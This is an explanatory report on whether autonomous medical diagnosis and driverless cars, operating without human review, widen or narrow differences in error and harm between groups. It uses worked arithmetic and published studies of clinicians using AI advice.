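# Driverless cars and automated medical diagnosis without human review: the effect on algorithmic bias

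## What it means to take the human out, and how bias is measured

Some cars now carry passengers without a human driver, and some medical programs issue diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed. Both make mistakes, and these can affect some groups, such as older patients or children crossing a road, more often than others. This pattern is usually called algorithmic bias. A person who checks the machine's work may catch some of the mistakes, so removing that person could make the bias worse. It could also reduce the bias if the person was adding mistakes of their own.

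Software can screen for diabetic retinopathy with or without human review. The disease is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can lead to blindness, and a photograph of the retina can reveal it early enough to treat. Without review, a clinic worker takes the photograph, software classifies it, and the clinic gives the patient a result on the spot. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes US clinics that work this way, where no person reviews the report and only patients with an abnormal result go on to an eye-care provider. With review, the software shows its answer to an eye doctor, who looks at the photograph and decides.

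Suppose the software classifies a diseased eye as healthy. Without human review, the patient goes home and comes back for a retest in twelve months, the normal interval according to *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*. If a doctor reviews the result, the doctor has a chance to notice the error.

*Screening Diabetic Retinopathy Using an Automated Retinal Image Analysis System* (Noriega, Meizner and colleagues, 2021) compared software, doctors, and doctors assisted by the software at an eye hospital in Mexico. Seventeen ophthalmologists graded photographs from 100 patients, half of whom needed referral according to the majority view of three retina specialists. On the hospital's patients, the software alone detected 95.2% of the cases that needed referral and correctly cleared 90% of the rest. The doctors alone detected 87.3%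 and cleared 86.8%. After seeing the software's answer, they detected 93.3% and cleared 89.3%. When the screen also displayed the software's confidence and a heat map of suspicious areas, they detected 91.5% but cleared only 79%, which would have sent many more people to a specialist unnecessarily.

Doctors in this trial therefore graded better with the software than without it, but no better than the software did alone. The result needs some caution because the doctors were still in specialist training and always graded their unaided photographs first, so practice may explain part of the later gain. The figures are also averages over all patients, so they don't show whether the missed cases were spread evenly among them.

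### Degrees of human involvement

An autonomous system is one whose output takes effect without a person approving it first. An assistive system advises a person, who makes the decision. Abramoff, Cunningham and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Utilizing Ophthalmic Images*, draw the same line and attach liability to it: the clinician answers for the performance of an assistive system, the company that created it for an autonomous one. (Michael Abramoff has a financial interest in Digital Diagnostics, which makes an autonomous retinal system.)

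In practice there are more than two arrangements, and they differ mainly in when a person looks:

- Prior review: a person checks each output before it takes effect. This is the strict sense of having a human in the loop.
- Live supervision: the machine acts, and a person watches and can intervene.
- Retrospective review: a person checks all or some outputs after they have taken effect. This is too late to prevent the first harm, but it may allow a clinic to recall a patient, and it can expose a pattern.
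- No review at all.

A car adjusts its steering and brakes continuously, which leaves no time for prior review, so the human check is live supervision. How much of that supervision remains is commonly described using the levels of driving automation set by the engineering body SAE International, which run from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere a competent human could drive). Under its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a Level 2 system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road, supervises and intervenes. A Level 3 system does all the driving within set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. The person does not have to watch, but must take over when the system requests it or the vehicle evidently fails. A Level 4 system also does all the driving within set conditions, but it brings the car to a safe state by itself if something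 goes wrong, so anyone inside is a passenger. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language gloss on the standard, treats anyone who is expected to pay attention as still driving.

These levels describe the role the design assigns to the person, whatever the person actually does. SAE International still counts someone who neglects the road as the driver, so a Level 2 car with a distracted driver is classified as having live supervision even though no one is supervising it.

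Medical software allows more opportunity for human review before a decision takes effect, and assistive diagnosis depends on that review. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (Saenz, Harned and colleagues, 2023) contrasts a tool that shows a radiologist the probability of an abnormality on an X-ray with one that identifies normal X-rays and writes the reports without a radiologist.

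Triage software falls between the two. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a category for such programs, which, *Revolutionizing Acute Stroke Care* explains, help to prioritise time-sensitive cases. If a doctor still reads every scan, a human reviews each diagnosis before it takes effect, but not the new order of the queue. A triage program that works less well for one group delays that group's care, which matters a great deal in a stroke. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* defines partly automated systems as those that make the medical decision themselves but ask for human input in certain instances. People then review only the cases that the software refers to them, so they miss the errors it makes with high confidence.

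The word "autonomous" does not reliably indicate how much human review a system receives. The American Medical Association, which maintains the procedure codes that US doctors use, defines three autonomous levels in *CPT Appendix S*. Its editorial panel revised the relevant definitions in May 2026. At Level I, a doctor must still accept or reject the software's recommendation before it takes effect. At Level II, the software can act by itself, but only after a reasonable opportunity to stop it. At Level III, the software starts managing the patient and continues unless a clinician intervenes, while doctors review its performance, typically over many interventions. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting separately what the machine can do, how far the work proceeds without human input and who can override it, because a single label can hide those differences.

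Systems with "no human in the loop" usually still involve people. The *Practice Guidelines for Ocular Telehealth-Diabetic Retinopathy, Third Edition* list the staff of a remote eye-screening programme: a licensed supervisor, a care coordinator, people who take the photographs, people who read them and an information-systems specialist. Autonomous grading replaces the readers, but the supervisor is still responsible for the programme, and a careless photographer can still spoil the test. Hospitals may also have committees that monitor a system's performance and fairness after it goes into use, as Saenz and colleagues describe. Driverless cars have remote assistance staff, who respond to requests from the car but do not steer it.

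*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* defines "autonomous" in this setting as the absence of a doctor's review at the point of care, with referral to a specialist afterwards. Specialists examine only the patients whom the software refers, so they can correct a false alarm but not a case where the software wrongly cleared someone.

### Measuring unequal error

Algorithmic bias here means a systematic difference between groups in how often a system errs, or in how harmful its errors are. A system can be biased even if no one intended it and it performs well overall. Abramoff and colleagues give the example of a system that is safe on average but less effective for people of a particular race, sex, age or income.

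The standard measures of bias all come from counting four kinds of result. In the invented example below, a program screens 1,000 people in each of two groups for a disease that 100 people in each group have.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased, detected (true positives) | 95 | 85 |
| Diseased, missed (false negatives) | 5 | 15 |
| Healthy, cleared (true negatives) | 810 | 765 |
| Healthy, flagged (false positives) | 90 | 135 |
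| Sensitivity | 95% | 85% |
| Miss rate | 5% | 15% |
| Specificity | 90% | 85% |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test detects, 95 out of 100 in group A. The miss rate is one minus sensitivity. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom the test correctly clears, 810 out of 900 in group A. For a pedestrian detector, the miss rate is the share of pedestrians it fails to detect. Specificity has no obvious equivalent in pedestrian detection, because nobody can count the places where no pedestrian was standing.

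We can compare the groups by the absolute gap between their error rates, here 15% minus 5%, or 10 percentage points, or by the ratio, here 15% divided by 5%, or 3. If an update cut the miss rates to 2% for group A and 8% for group B, the gap would shrink to 6 points while the ratio rose to 4. Group B would be safer than before, but its members would now be four times as likely as group A's to be missed. A claim that bias has grown therefore means little unless we know which measure it uses. The choice of rate matters too, because the same update would move the ratio of the two sensitivities from 1.12 to 1.07, which looks nearly equal.

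An overall figure can hide all of this. If group B made up a tenth of the patients, the program in the table would have an overall sensitivity of 94%, even though its sensitivity for group B is 85%. Only a breakdown by group reveals the difference, and breakdowns are rare. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices that the FDA cleared up to 2023. It found a bias assessment for 60 of them (8.7%) and the demographic characteristics of the test population for 31 (4.5%). Samples were also small, with a median of 300 where a size was reported. A group that made up a tenth of such a sample would contribute about 30 cases, only some of them with the disease, so one extra miss could change its miss rate by several percentage points or more.

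Groups can have equal error rates and still suffer unequal harm, because the same error can hurt some people more than others. A missed diagnosis is worse for a patient who has no other doctor to notice it, and a collision at a given speed is more dangerous to a frail pedestrian than to a fit one.

### Where the differences come from

The simplest source of bias is too little data about a group. If the training images contain few wheelchair users, a model has few examples from which to learn what they look like.

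Labels can reflect past inequality. If doctors overlooked a disease in women, the records list sick women as healthy, and a model that reproduces those records perfectly will repeat the oversight. More data of the same kind does not help. Abramoff and colleagues warn that even complete and representative data can reflect existing bias in healthcare and repeat it at scale.

Sensors may work less well for some people. According to the *Practice Guidelines for Ocular Telehealth-Diabetic Retinopathy, Third Edition*, people with diabetes, particularly those over 50, often have smaller pupils and more cataracts, which can limit the quality of a photograph taken through an undilated pupil. In the studies the guidelines tabulate, an average of 24% of single-field photographs were ungradable without dilating drops, compared with 8% when drops were used. A doctor with the same poor photograph may do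 no better than the software.

Finally, a model can learn a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. For example, if the hospital with the sickest patients uses one make of scanner, the model can learn to treat the look of that scanner's images as a sign of illness and become less accurate for patients at other hospitals.

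### The human process as the baseline

None of these sources depends on whether a person reviews the output. Review matters because it may correct the resulting errors, leave them alone or add others, and it may do so unevenly across groups. A fair test therefore compares the machine with the human process it replaces, which has its own faults. Abramoff and colleagues report that different clinicians evaluate the same patient differently in 30 to 50% of cases. How accurate clinicians appear also depends heavily on the standard used to judge them. Abramoff and colleagues cite a sensitivity of only 33 or 34% for ophthalmologists performing the diabetic eye exam. The figure in the Mexican trial was 87.3%, probably in large part because the trial judged doctors against other doctors who had graded the same photographs.

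A clinician's habits may suit the local population in a way that a single program for everyone does not. Abramoff and colleagues estimate that a clinician sees no more than 30,000 to 40,000 patients in a career, while one algorithm can serve hundreds of millions, so any disparity the algorithm produces reaches far more people.

Sometimes the alternative to the machine is no examination at all. Abramoff and colleagues account for this with "population achieved sensitivity", the share of all cases in a population that a test finds. It is roughly the test's sensitivity multiplied by the share of people who take it. A test with 85% sensitivity that 15% of people take finds about 13% of cases. A less sensitive test that many more people take could find more cases, and could narrow the difference between groups if the additional people came mostly from the group that previously went untested.

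Direct evidence on what human review adds is scarce. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* found that of 717 radiology devices with documents on file at the FDA, only 56, or 8%, had been tested with a human in the loop. Most of the others have no premarket measurement of how the doctor and the software perform together, let alone for each group of patients. For both cars and clinics, studies need to establish whether removing review widens the differences in harm between groups compared with the human process being replaced. This widening is called amplification, and it can occur in the absolute gap, the ratio or both.

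## How an unreviewed error differs from a reviewed one

How much removing the reviewer harms a group depends on how often the reviewer corrected the machine's mistakes about its members and how often the reviewer wrongly overruled the machine.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a system errs in a share e of the cases in a group. A reviewer catches a share c of those errors (the catch rate) and wrongly overturns a share i of the correct outputs. The group's error rate after review is:

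e(1 − c) + (1 − e)i

The part before the plus sign counts machine errors that the reviewer misses, and the part after it counts errors that the reviewer adds. Without review, the error rate is e.

All three quantities can differ between groups. A hypothetical system errs in 5% of cases in group A and 10% in group B, so without review the gap is 5 percentage points and the ratio is 2. The table gives four invented pairs of catch rates and assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct output (i = 0).

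| Errors caught (A, B) | Error rate after review (A, B) | Gap after review | Ratio after review | Effect of removing review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 60% | 2%, 4% | 2 points | 2 | Gap widens, ratio unchanged |
| 70%, 30% | 1.5%, 7% | 5.5 points | 4.7 | Gap and ratio narrow |
| 50%, 70% | 2.5%, 3% | 0.5 points | 1.2 | Gap and ratio widen |
| 60%, 40% | 2%, 6% | 4 points | 3 | Gap widens, ratio narrows |

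If reviewers catch the same share of errors in both groups, removing review widens the gap in error rates from 2 percentage points to 5, but members of group B remain twice as likely as members of group A to suffer an error. If reviewers catch 70% of group A's errors and 30% of group B's, they make the inequality worse, and removing them reduces both the gap and the ratio between the error rates, although group B's error rate still rises from 7% to 10%. If reviewers catch a larger share of group B's errors than of group A's, removing them increases both the gap and the ratio.

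Two rules cover every case with i = 0 in which group B still has the higher error rate after review. Removing review widens the ratio only if reviewers had a higher catch rate for group B. It widens the gap if reviewers were preventing more errors per hundred cases in group B than in group A. Because group B starts with twice as many errors, removing review would widen the gap even if reviewers caught group B's errors at just over half the rate they caught group A's. This happens in the last row of the table.

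Reviewers can also add errors by overturning correct outputs. Correct outputs far outnumber errors, so overturning even a small share of them can cancel the benefit of review. In group A, catching 60% of the errors prevents 3 errors per hundred cases, but overturning 4% of the correct outputs adds 3.8. This harm can also differ between groups. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors in both groups but overturn 2% of group A's correct outputs and 6% of group B's, the error rates after review are 3.9% and 9.4%. Without review, the rates would be 5% and 10%, so the gap would narrow slightly, from 5.5 percentage points to 5, and the ratio would fall from 2.4 to 2.

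The Mexican trial of retinal screening gives a sense of how large i can be. The software alone missed 4.8% of the patients who needed referral, while doctors who had seen its answer missed 6.7%. The doctors must therefore have overruled at least about 2% of the software's correct detections, and more if they caught any of its misses.

Showing that autonomy amplifies bias therefore requires error rates by group for both the machine alone and the reviewed process, not just evidence that the machine is biased. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion from a formal model and a laboratory experiment. In the model, hiding people's group membership from the algorithm can increase the final disparity when a biased person makes the decision. Review did help in child protection, where *Better Together?* (2025) estimates that an algorithm choosing alone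 which families to investigate would have produced larger disparities by race, ethnicity, gender and social status than people did with the algorithm's help.

### Why catch rates differ

According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, detecting errors depends on how detectable they are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. A reviewer's general accuracy is a poor guide to the share of the machine's errors they will catch, because the cases the machine gets wrong may be hard for everyone.

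Doctors can also struggle with the images that AI gets wrong. For *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026), researchers ran several image classifiers on dermatoscopic images (magnified photographs of skin lesions) and selected those that every classifier got wrong. They then showed these images and a control group to dermatologists, whose accuracy fell sharply on the misclassified images, partly because of poor image quality. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a similar overlap in mammography, where lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI.

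The effect of removing review depends on what causes group B's extra errors. If they come from blurred photographs, which hamper doctors too, removing the doctor harms group B relatively little. If they come from a shortcut, such as relying on the look of one hospital's scanner, the doctor has no reason to make the same mistake and may catch most of them, so removing review would harm group B the most. Only measuring how often doctors catch these errors can show which situation is more common.

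### Volume and speed

The number of people harmed depends on both the error rate and how many cases the system handles before anyone finds the fault. Human reviewers limit the number of cases because they work slowly. Suppose software misses 5 more cases per hundred in group B than in group A, and the fault takes ten weeks to discover. A clinic whose doctors can review 100 diseased patients from group B a week would miss 50 extra cases, even if the doctors caught none of the software's errors. An autonomous service that handles 1,000 such patients a week would miss 500 extra cases.

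Neither the gap nor the ratio changes in this example. Testing more patients multiplies the effect of an existing inequality, but also the number of correct diagnoses. If the other 900 patients would otherwise have had no test, most of them are better off. The software compares less favourably when it replaces tests people were already getting.

### The same mistake everywhere

A patient who doubts a diagnosis can ask for a second opinion, which works best if the second examiner tends to make different mistakes from the first. If two programs each miss 5% of group A's cases and 10% of group B's, and their misses are independent, both programs will miss only 0.25% of group A's cases and 1% of group B's. If the second clinic runs the same program as the first, it will repeat the same misses, and the rates will stay at 5% and 10%. The independent opinion narrows the gap between the groups from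 5 percentage points to 0.75, although group B's miss rate is then four times group A's instead of twice.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan called the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers "algorithmic monoculture". Their *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) shows that when employers compete for staff, a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of hiring even if it is more accurate in each individual case. This result has little direct bearing on patients. For them, the more pressing question is whether different programs fail the same people.

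Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measured correlated failure by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. In the example above, two copies of one program would score 10 for group B, because both miss the same 10%, whereas independent programs would both miss only 1%. The researchers then trained models for several tasks on credit and census records, giving some sets of models the same training sample and others separate samples from the same source. Sharing the sample generally made the models fail the same people more often, even though average error rates were almost identical. The effect was much stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so a comparison of groups can miss serious harm from correlated failure.

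Researchers also expected models adapted from one foundation model, a large general-purpose model trained on broad data, to fail the same people, but the evidence was mixed. Image classifiers built on a shared foundation model failed the same people less often than classifiers trained from scratch on one narrow dataset, perhaps because the broader data kept them from learning the narrow dataset's quirks.

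Products from different companies also fail on the same inputs. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) examined commercial systems for recognising facial emotion, spoken commands and the sentiment of text, with three systems for each task. In all eleven datasets, all three systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. In many of the datasets, about half of the most accurate system's errors were ones that both rivals also made.

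The same study compared two skin-cancer models with two dermatologists on 656 images. For the darkest skin, both models got the same image wrong 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent. For the lightest skin, they did so 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists shared even more of their errors overall, so a second human opinion was no more independent than a second model's, but the overlap did not vary significantly with skin tone. With only two models and two doctors, the result is suggestive at best.

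Newer systems have the same problem. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven on 32 difficult cases from real patients. All seven failed on 11 of the cases, often in the same way. On one hip X-ray, for example, every system missed the same second fracture. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had made them. These were general exam questions rather than diagnoses, but the finding suggests that better models will not by themselves make second opinions more independent.

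Models may fail on the same cases partly because those cases are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models which succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more than independence predicts, even if neither has influenced the other. Toups and colleagues found some support for this, since the two skin models shared no more errors than independence predicts on images that both dermatologists had judged correctly. But on the emotion data, all three products failed on some faces that people found easy to label. The explanation makes little difference to the patient, who still cannot get a correct answer by going elsewhere.

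Whether this is unjust as well as harmful is a separate dispute. Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an arbitrary decision is not normally a moral concern, but becomes one when the same algorithm, or several based on the same data, can shut a person out across many settings. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of applicants end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. This reply does not apply well to medicine, because missing one patient's cancer does not free a correct diagnosis for someone else. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if each employer hired everyone above a fixed score, a variety of algorithms would give an applicant a better chance, and diagnosis is more like that situation.

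Nobody on the road can seek a second opinion on a driverless car's decision. Cars running the same software can repeat the same mistake in similar conditions, whereas human drivers' faults vary from person to person.

### Lost corrections

When a doctor overrules a program, the clinic also gains a record of the image, the program's answer and the doctor's answer. Developers can use these records to retrain the program, and safety staff can watch for a rise in overrides. An autonomous system doesn't produce such records in ordinary use, so someone must pay to create them.

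Reviewing a sample of cases afterward can partly make up for the lack of human review, but this is difficult for small groups. Suppose a service screens 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 belong to group B, and 100 people in group B have the disease. If the program misses 10% of those 100 cases, a random 5% sample of all patients would include, on average, only 0.5 of the 10 misses. To estimate the miss rate for group B, the service would have to sample that group much more heavily, which requires recording who belongs to it.

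*Complementary Vulnerabilities* proposes an audit that compares the errors of clinicians and models on the same cases. Hospitals can run it only if they have a reference standard for judging those cases, and repeating it after every change is hardest when the vendor updates the software often.

Reviewers' corrections can be misleading. In the example with catch rates of 70% and 30%, reviewers correct 3.5 outputs per hundred in group A and 3 per hundred in group B. A manager who looked only at the override log would conclude that the program worked slightly better for group B, although its error rate there is twice as high. Developers who retrained the program on those corrections would have fewer examples of its mistakes from group B, where they are needed more. Losing this feedback is a disadvantage of removing human review, but the feedback's value depends on the same catch rates as the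 value of the review itself.

### Errors that nobody sees

In autonomous eye screening, specialists never see the patients whom the program wrongly clears. Only symptoms, a later screen or luck can reveal these errors.

*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports 18 cancers found after a negative breast screen, at a median delay of 239 days, among women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips. Nine were found on additional magnetic resonance scans for women at high risk, which most women do not have. Eight appeared as lumps that could be felt, and one was found by chance on a chest scan. The AI tool had marked the correct location in only 3 of the 18.

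This affects measured bias as well as individual patients. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review covering 447,676 screening mammograms, found that reported error rates varied partly with how thoroughly each study had established who had cancer. If people in group B see doctors less often or wait longer to seek help, fewer of their missed cancers will enter the records during a study, and the program will look safer for them than it is. Group labels are often missing too. *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems*, a study of the UK screening programme, had ethnicity data for fewer than 30% of the women, so the researchers could not check whether the algorithms worked equally well across ethnic groups.

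An unreviewed error is more likely to go unnoticed in medicine than on the road, where people generally notice a collision at once. This problem is particularly serious for software that issues "normal" reports on its own, because every error in those reports is a missed abnormality.

### Deciding the easy cases and deferring the rest

Partly automated systems decide the cases in which their confidence is high and pass the rest to a person. Researchers call this selective classification, or learning to defer when the system is also trained to predict which cases a person would handle better. The share of cases the system decides is its coverage. Raising the required confidence lowers coverage and usually improves average accuracy on the cases the system still decides.

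Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested how this affects different groups. They trained standard models on five datasets of photographs, text and chest X-rays, each containing a known shortcut. The X-ray task was to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube, and these are the patients whose illness may still be undiagnosed.

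The researchers raised the confidence threshold step by step and recorded accuracy for each group on the cases the model still decided. Average accuracy rose on every dataset. Accuracy for the worst-served group fell steadily on one dataset, where the model's more confident predictions about that group were more likely to be wrong. On three other datasets, including the X-rays, the group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

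Even when every group gained, the gains were unequal. On a language task, lowering coverage from 100% to 50% cut the error rate from 35% to 25% for the worst-served group and from 23% to 5% for the next-worst group. The gap between their error rates grew from 12 to 20 points, and the ratio rose from 1.5 to 5.

Deferring uncertain cases to a human doesn't correct a program's confident errors, and the worst-served groups had an unusually large number of these. Jones and colleagues proved that deferral can help the worst-served group at least as much as spreading the same deferrals evenly across groups only if the program meets a condition. When it begins to defer, the share of that group's cases on the border of deferral, divided by the share for everyone else, must be at least the ratio of their error rates. If group B's error rate is 10% and group A's is 5%, the program would have to start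 deferring group B's cases at least twice as readily as group A's. In simulations, programs rarely met the condition.

The researchers partly remedied the problem by training the model to minimise error for the worst-served group instead of average error. Deferral then improved accuracy for every group. This method needs group labels during training, which developers often lack. The experiments also covered only the cases the machine decided, not what people did with the rest.

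That omission matters because patients are affected by both the program's decisions and the doctors'. Suppose a program decides 90% of group A's cases with a 3% error rate and 70% of group B's with a 6% error rate, and would have erred in 5% and 10% of cases if it had decided them all. If doctors err in 8% of the deferred cases, the total error rates are 3.5% and 6.6%, a smaller gap and a slightly smaller ratio than under full autonomy. If the deferred cases are harder and doctors err in 20% of them, the totals are 4.7% and 10.2%, and both the gap and the ratio are larger than under full autonomy. Deferring more of group B's cases can therefore protect its members or leave them worse off, depending on how often the doctors who receive those cases err.

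Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Unequal Uncertainty* that uncertainty tends to concentrate in under-represented groups, so a neutral threshold can lead to unequal treatment. In one design they consider, a person makes every decision but sees only the program's high-confidence predictions. Members of some groups would then more often get slower, unaided judgments, which the researchers argue may amount to unlawful discrimination in the UK. They prefer to show every prediction and attach a warning to the uncertain ones, but accept that nobody yet knows whether this improves decisions.

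Deferral rates can be similar across groups. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), a study of software that predicts pupils' answers, the program abstained on 19–22% of cases for each gender category. But abstention rose with age, from 15–18% for the younger year groups to 22–29% for the older ones.

People may also judge deferred cases differently from ordinary ones. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays in which the rarer class made up about 3% of the training images. When the methods deferred 10% of all images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the rarer class. In the paper's next experiment, 226 people classified images of galaxies that a program had deferred. Participants given a heavily lopsided set were less accurate on its more common type than those given a balanced set, apparently because long runs of the same answer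 made them doubt their judgment. The participants were not doctors and the classes were not demographic groups, but the experiment undermines the usual assumption that human accuracy stays the same whichever cases the machine defers.

Clinicians may also infer something from the absence of a prediction. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), incorrect predictions made hospital clinicians' treatment decisions less accurate, and withholding those predictions restored some of the lost accuracy. But when predictions were withheld, clinicians more often left patients who needed treatment untreated than when they worked without AI. This increase appeared only among clinicians new to AI.

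In experiments with people, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) found that giving reviewers a list of possible answers, rather than no list, could widen differences between groups (*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*). Making the lists equally likely to contain the right answer for every group increased the disparity further, while making them equally long for every group reduced it.

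The most encouraging result comes from a system designed for fairness. In *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation*, Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each patient group and another model to choose whether one of these, a clinician or a combination should make the diagnosis. The system does not need to know a new patient's group. Across four collections of medical images, it outperformed the alternatives on both accuracy and a measure that penalises differences between groups. However, the clinicians were simulated and their errors were random. Real doctors often struggle with the images that are difficult for the software, so the benefit in a clinic could be considerably smaller.

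All these designs depend on the program detecting when it may be wrong. In the *ClinEdge* tests, no system expressed uncertainty, asked for a better image or declined to answer in any case it failed. A deferral rule based on the systems' stated confidence would have sent none of these failures to a doctor.

### The advantage of having one thing to fix

The uniformity of a single model can also be an advantage. An auditor can run the same test cases through it for every group, and a developer who finds a fault can correct it for all users in one update. Nobody can do that with thousands of doctors or millions of drivers, whose biases differ and whose habits change slowly. Hedden and Raghavan make this point about hiring, where a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect and remove because it ties outcomes directly to one ranking.

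*RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI, cites evidence that companies fixed biased commercial systems after researchers published audits that named them. It also describes a widely used risk score that steered Black patients away from extra care because it predicted healthcare spending, which was lower for people with poor access to care. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, replacing spending as the measure substantially increased the proportion of Black patients selected for extra help. Retraining every doctor who underestimated the needs of Black patients would have been a far larger task.

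Updates do not necessarily help the people who most need them, though. Toups and colleagues examined each case where a commercial system improved between 2020 and 2022. On average, examples that both rival systems had also got wrong made up 27% of those the system could have improved on, but only 10% of the improvement. One Amazon update to a sentiment program corrected 78 errors that all three systems had shared and introduced 78 new ones. Average accuracy rose, so a developer who checked only that figure would have considered the update a success.

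A company can correct a biased model everywhere in a day. This advantage is strongest where someone tests each update on every group and keeps looking for missed cases after release. Missed cases are harder to find without human review, because no reviewer sees the cases that the software cleared. If nobody follows up with the patients who were sent home, the bias may go unnoticed for years.

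## Whether human reviewers correct biased outputs

Few experiments measure how many of the software's errors reviewers catch in each group of patients. Most experiments instead compare the decisions of people who received advice from software with those of people who did not. This comparison shows how much the software can mislead people, but not what a clinic would lose by removing its reviewers.

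### Fair advice with unequal results

*Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) tested 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors from 39 countries on photographs of skin disease. For each photograph, the doctors listed up to three possible diagnoses. They then saw a suggestion from software and could put it first, add it to their list or ignore it. The software was right 47% of the time and about equally accurate on light and dark skin, so the experiment tested whether doctors who saw its suggestions would also be equally accurate on both.

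Without the software, dermatologists listed the right disease for 38% of the photographs and primary-care doctors for 19%. These figures are low partly because the doctors had only a single image and had to name the disease themselves. Both groups were about 4 percentage points less accurate on dark skin.

With the software's help, dermatologists' first choice was right on 36% of photographs of the eight main diseases, up from 27%, and primary-care doctors' first choice was right on 22%, up from 13%. The accuracy gap between light and dark skin did not change significantly among dermatologists, but it grew by 5 percentage points among primary-care doctors, who improved less on dark skin than on light skin. Groh and colleagues suggest that primary-care doctors could not confidently rule out some of the software's proposed diagnoses on dark skin.

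The extra inequality therefore came from the people making the final decision. On its own, the software was right more often than the doctors who had its help, and its accuracy barely varied with skin tone. The comparison is rough because the software chose from only nine categories, while the doctors could name any disease. Still, in a clinic where only generalists review software like this, removing the review could make diagnosis more equal.

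When the software was wrong, the doctors replaced a correct first choice with its suggestion less than 2% of the time. When the software and all of a doctor's own diagnoses were wrong, dermatologists made the software's suggestion their first choice 10% of the time and primary-care doctors 14%. Doctors who did not know the answer had little to check the software against. The researchers told participants the right diagnosis after each photograph, which gave them a chance to learn when to trust the software. Clinicians seldom get such prompt feedback.

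### Biased advice

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested how biased software affects clinicians' diagnoses. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read about patients with acute respiratory failure. They judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. They assessed two cases unaided and six with software predictions. Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

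Without a model's help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3. The magazine The Hospitalist reports that most of the loss came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often accepted diagnoses of diseases the patients did not have.

Half the clinicians also saw a heat map showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. Regulators had suggested that such explanations could help clinicians catch faulty reasoning. For the biased models, the maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the prediction, but the accuracy of those who saw the maps still fell by 9.1 points.

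The experiment shows that trained clinicians can follow a biased prediction even when the screen displays a clear sign of the bias. It does not show how many of the biased models' errors the clinicians caught, because it compared them with unaided clinicians and not with the models alone.

In an experiment on emergency calls, changing the wording of the advice worked better than explaining it. For *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line. Each summary described a man in a mental-health emergency, and participants chose whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers varied the man's race and religion at random. Participants who received no advice treated the groups about equally.

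Other participants received advice from a model that was more likely to recommend the police for African-American and Muslim men. Among clinicians who saw these recommendations, the odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for an African-American man as for a white man, and 1.49 times as high for a Muslim man as for a man whose religion the summary did not mention. When the same model flagged a call for "risk of violence" without recommending an action, neither difference was significant. Flags from an unbiased model still influenced clinicians, so they were not simply ignoring flags.

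The result for clinicians is tentative, because both odds ratios only just reached statistical significance. The summaries also stated race and religion explicitly, which may have put participants on their guard and hidden biases they would show in practice. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical article on responsibility for decisions made with AI, points out that purely descriptive information can still favour particular goals and values. The flags are an example, because someone had chosen to have the software look for violence.

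### Good advice that doctors underuse

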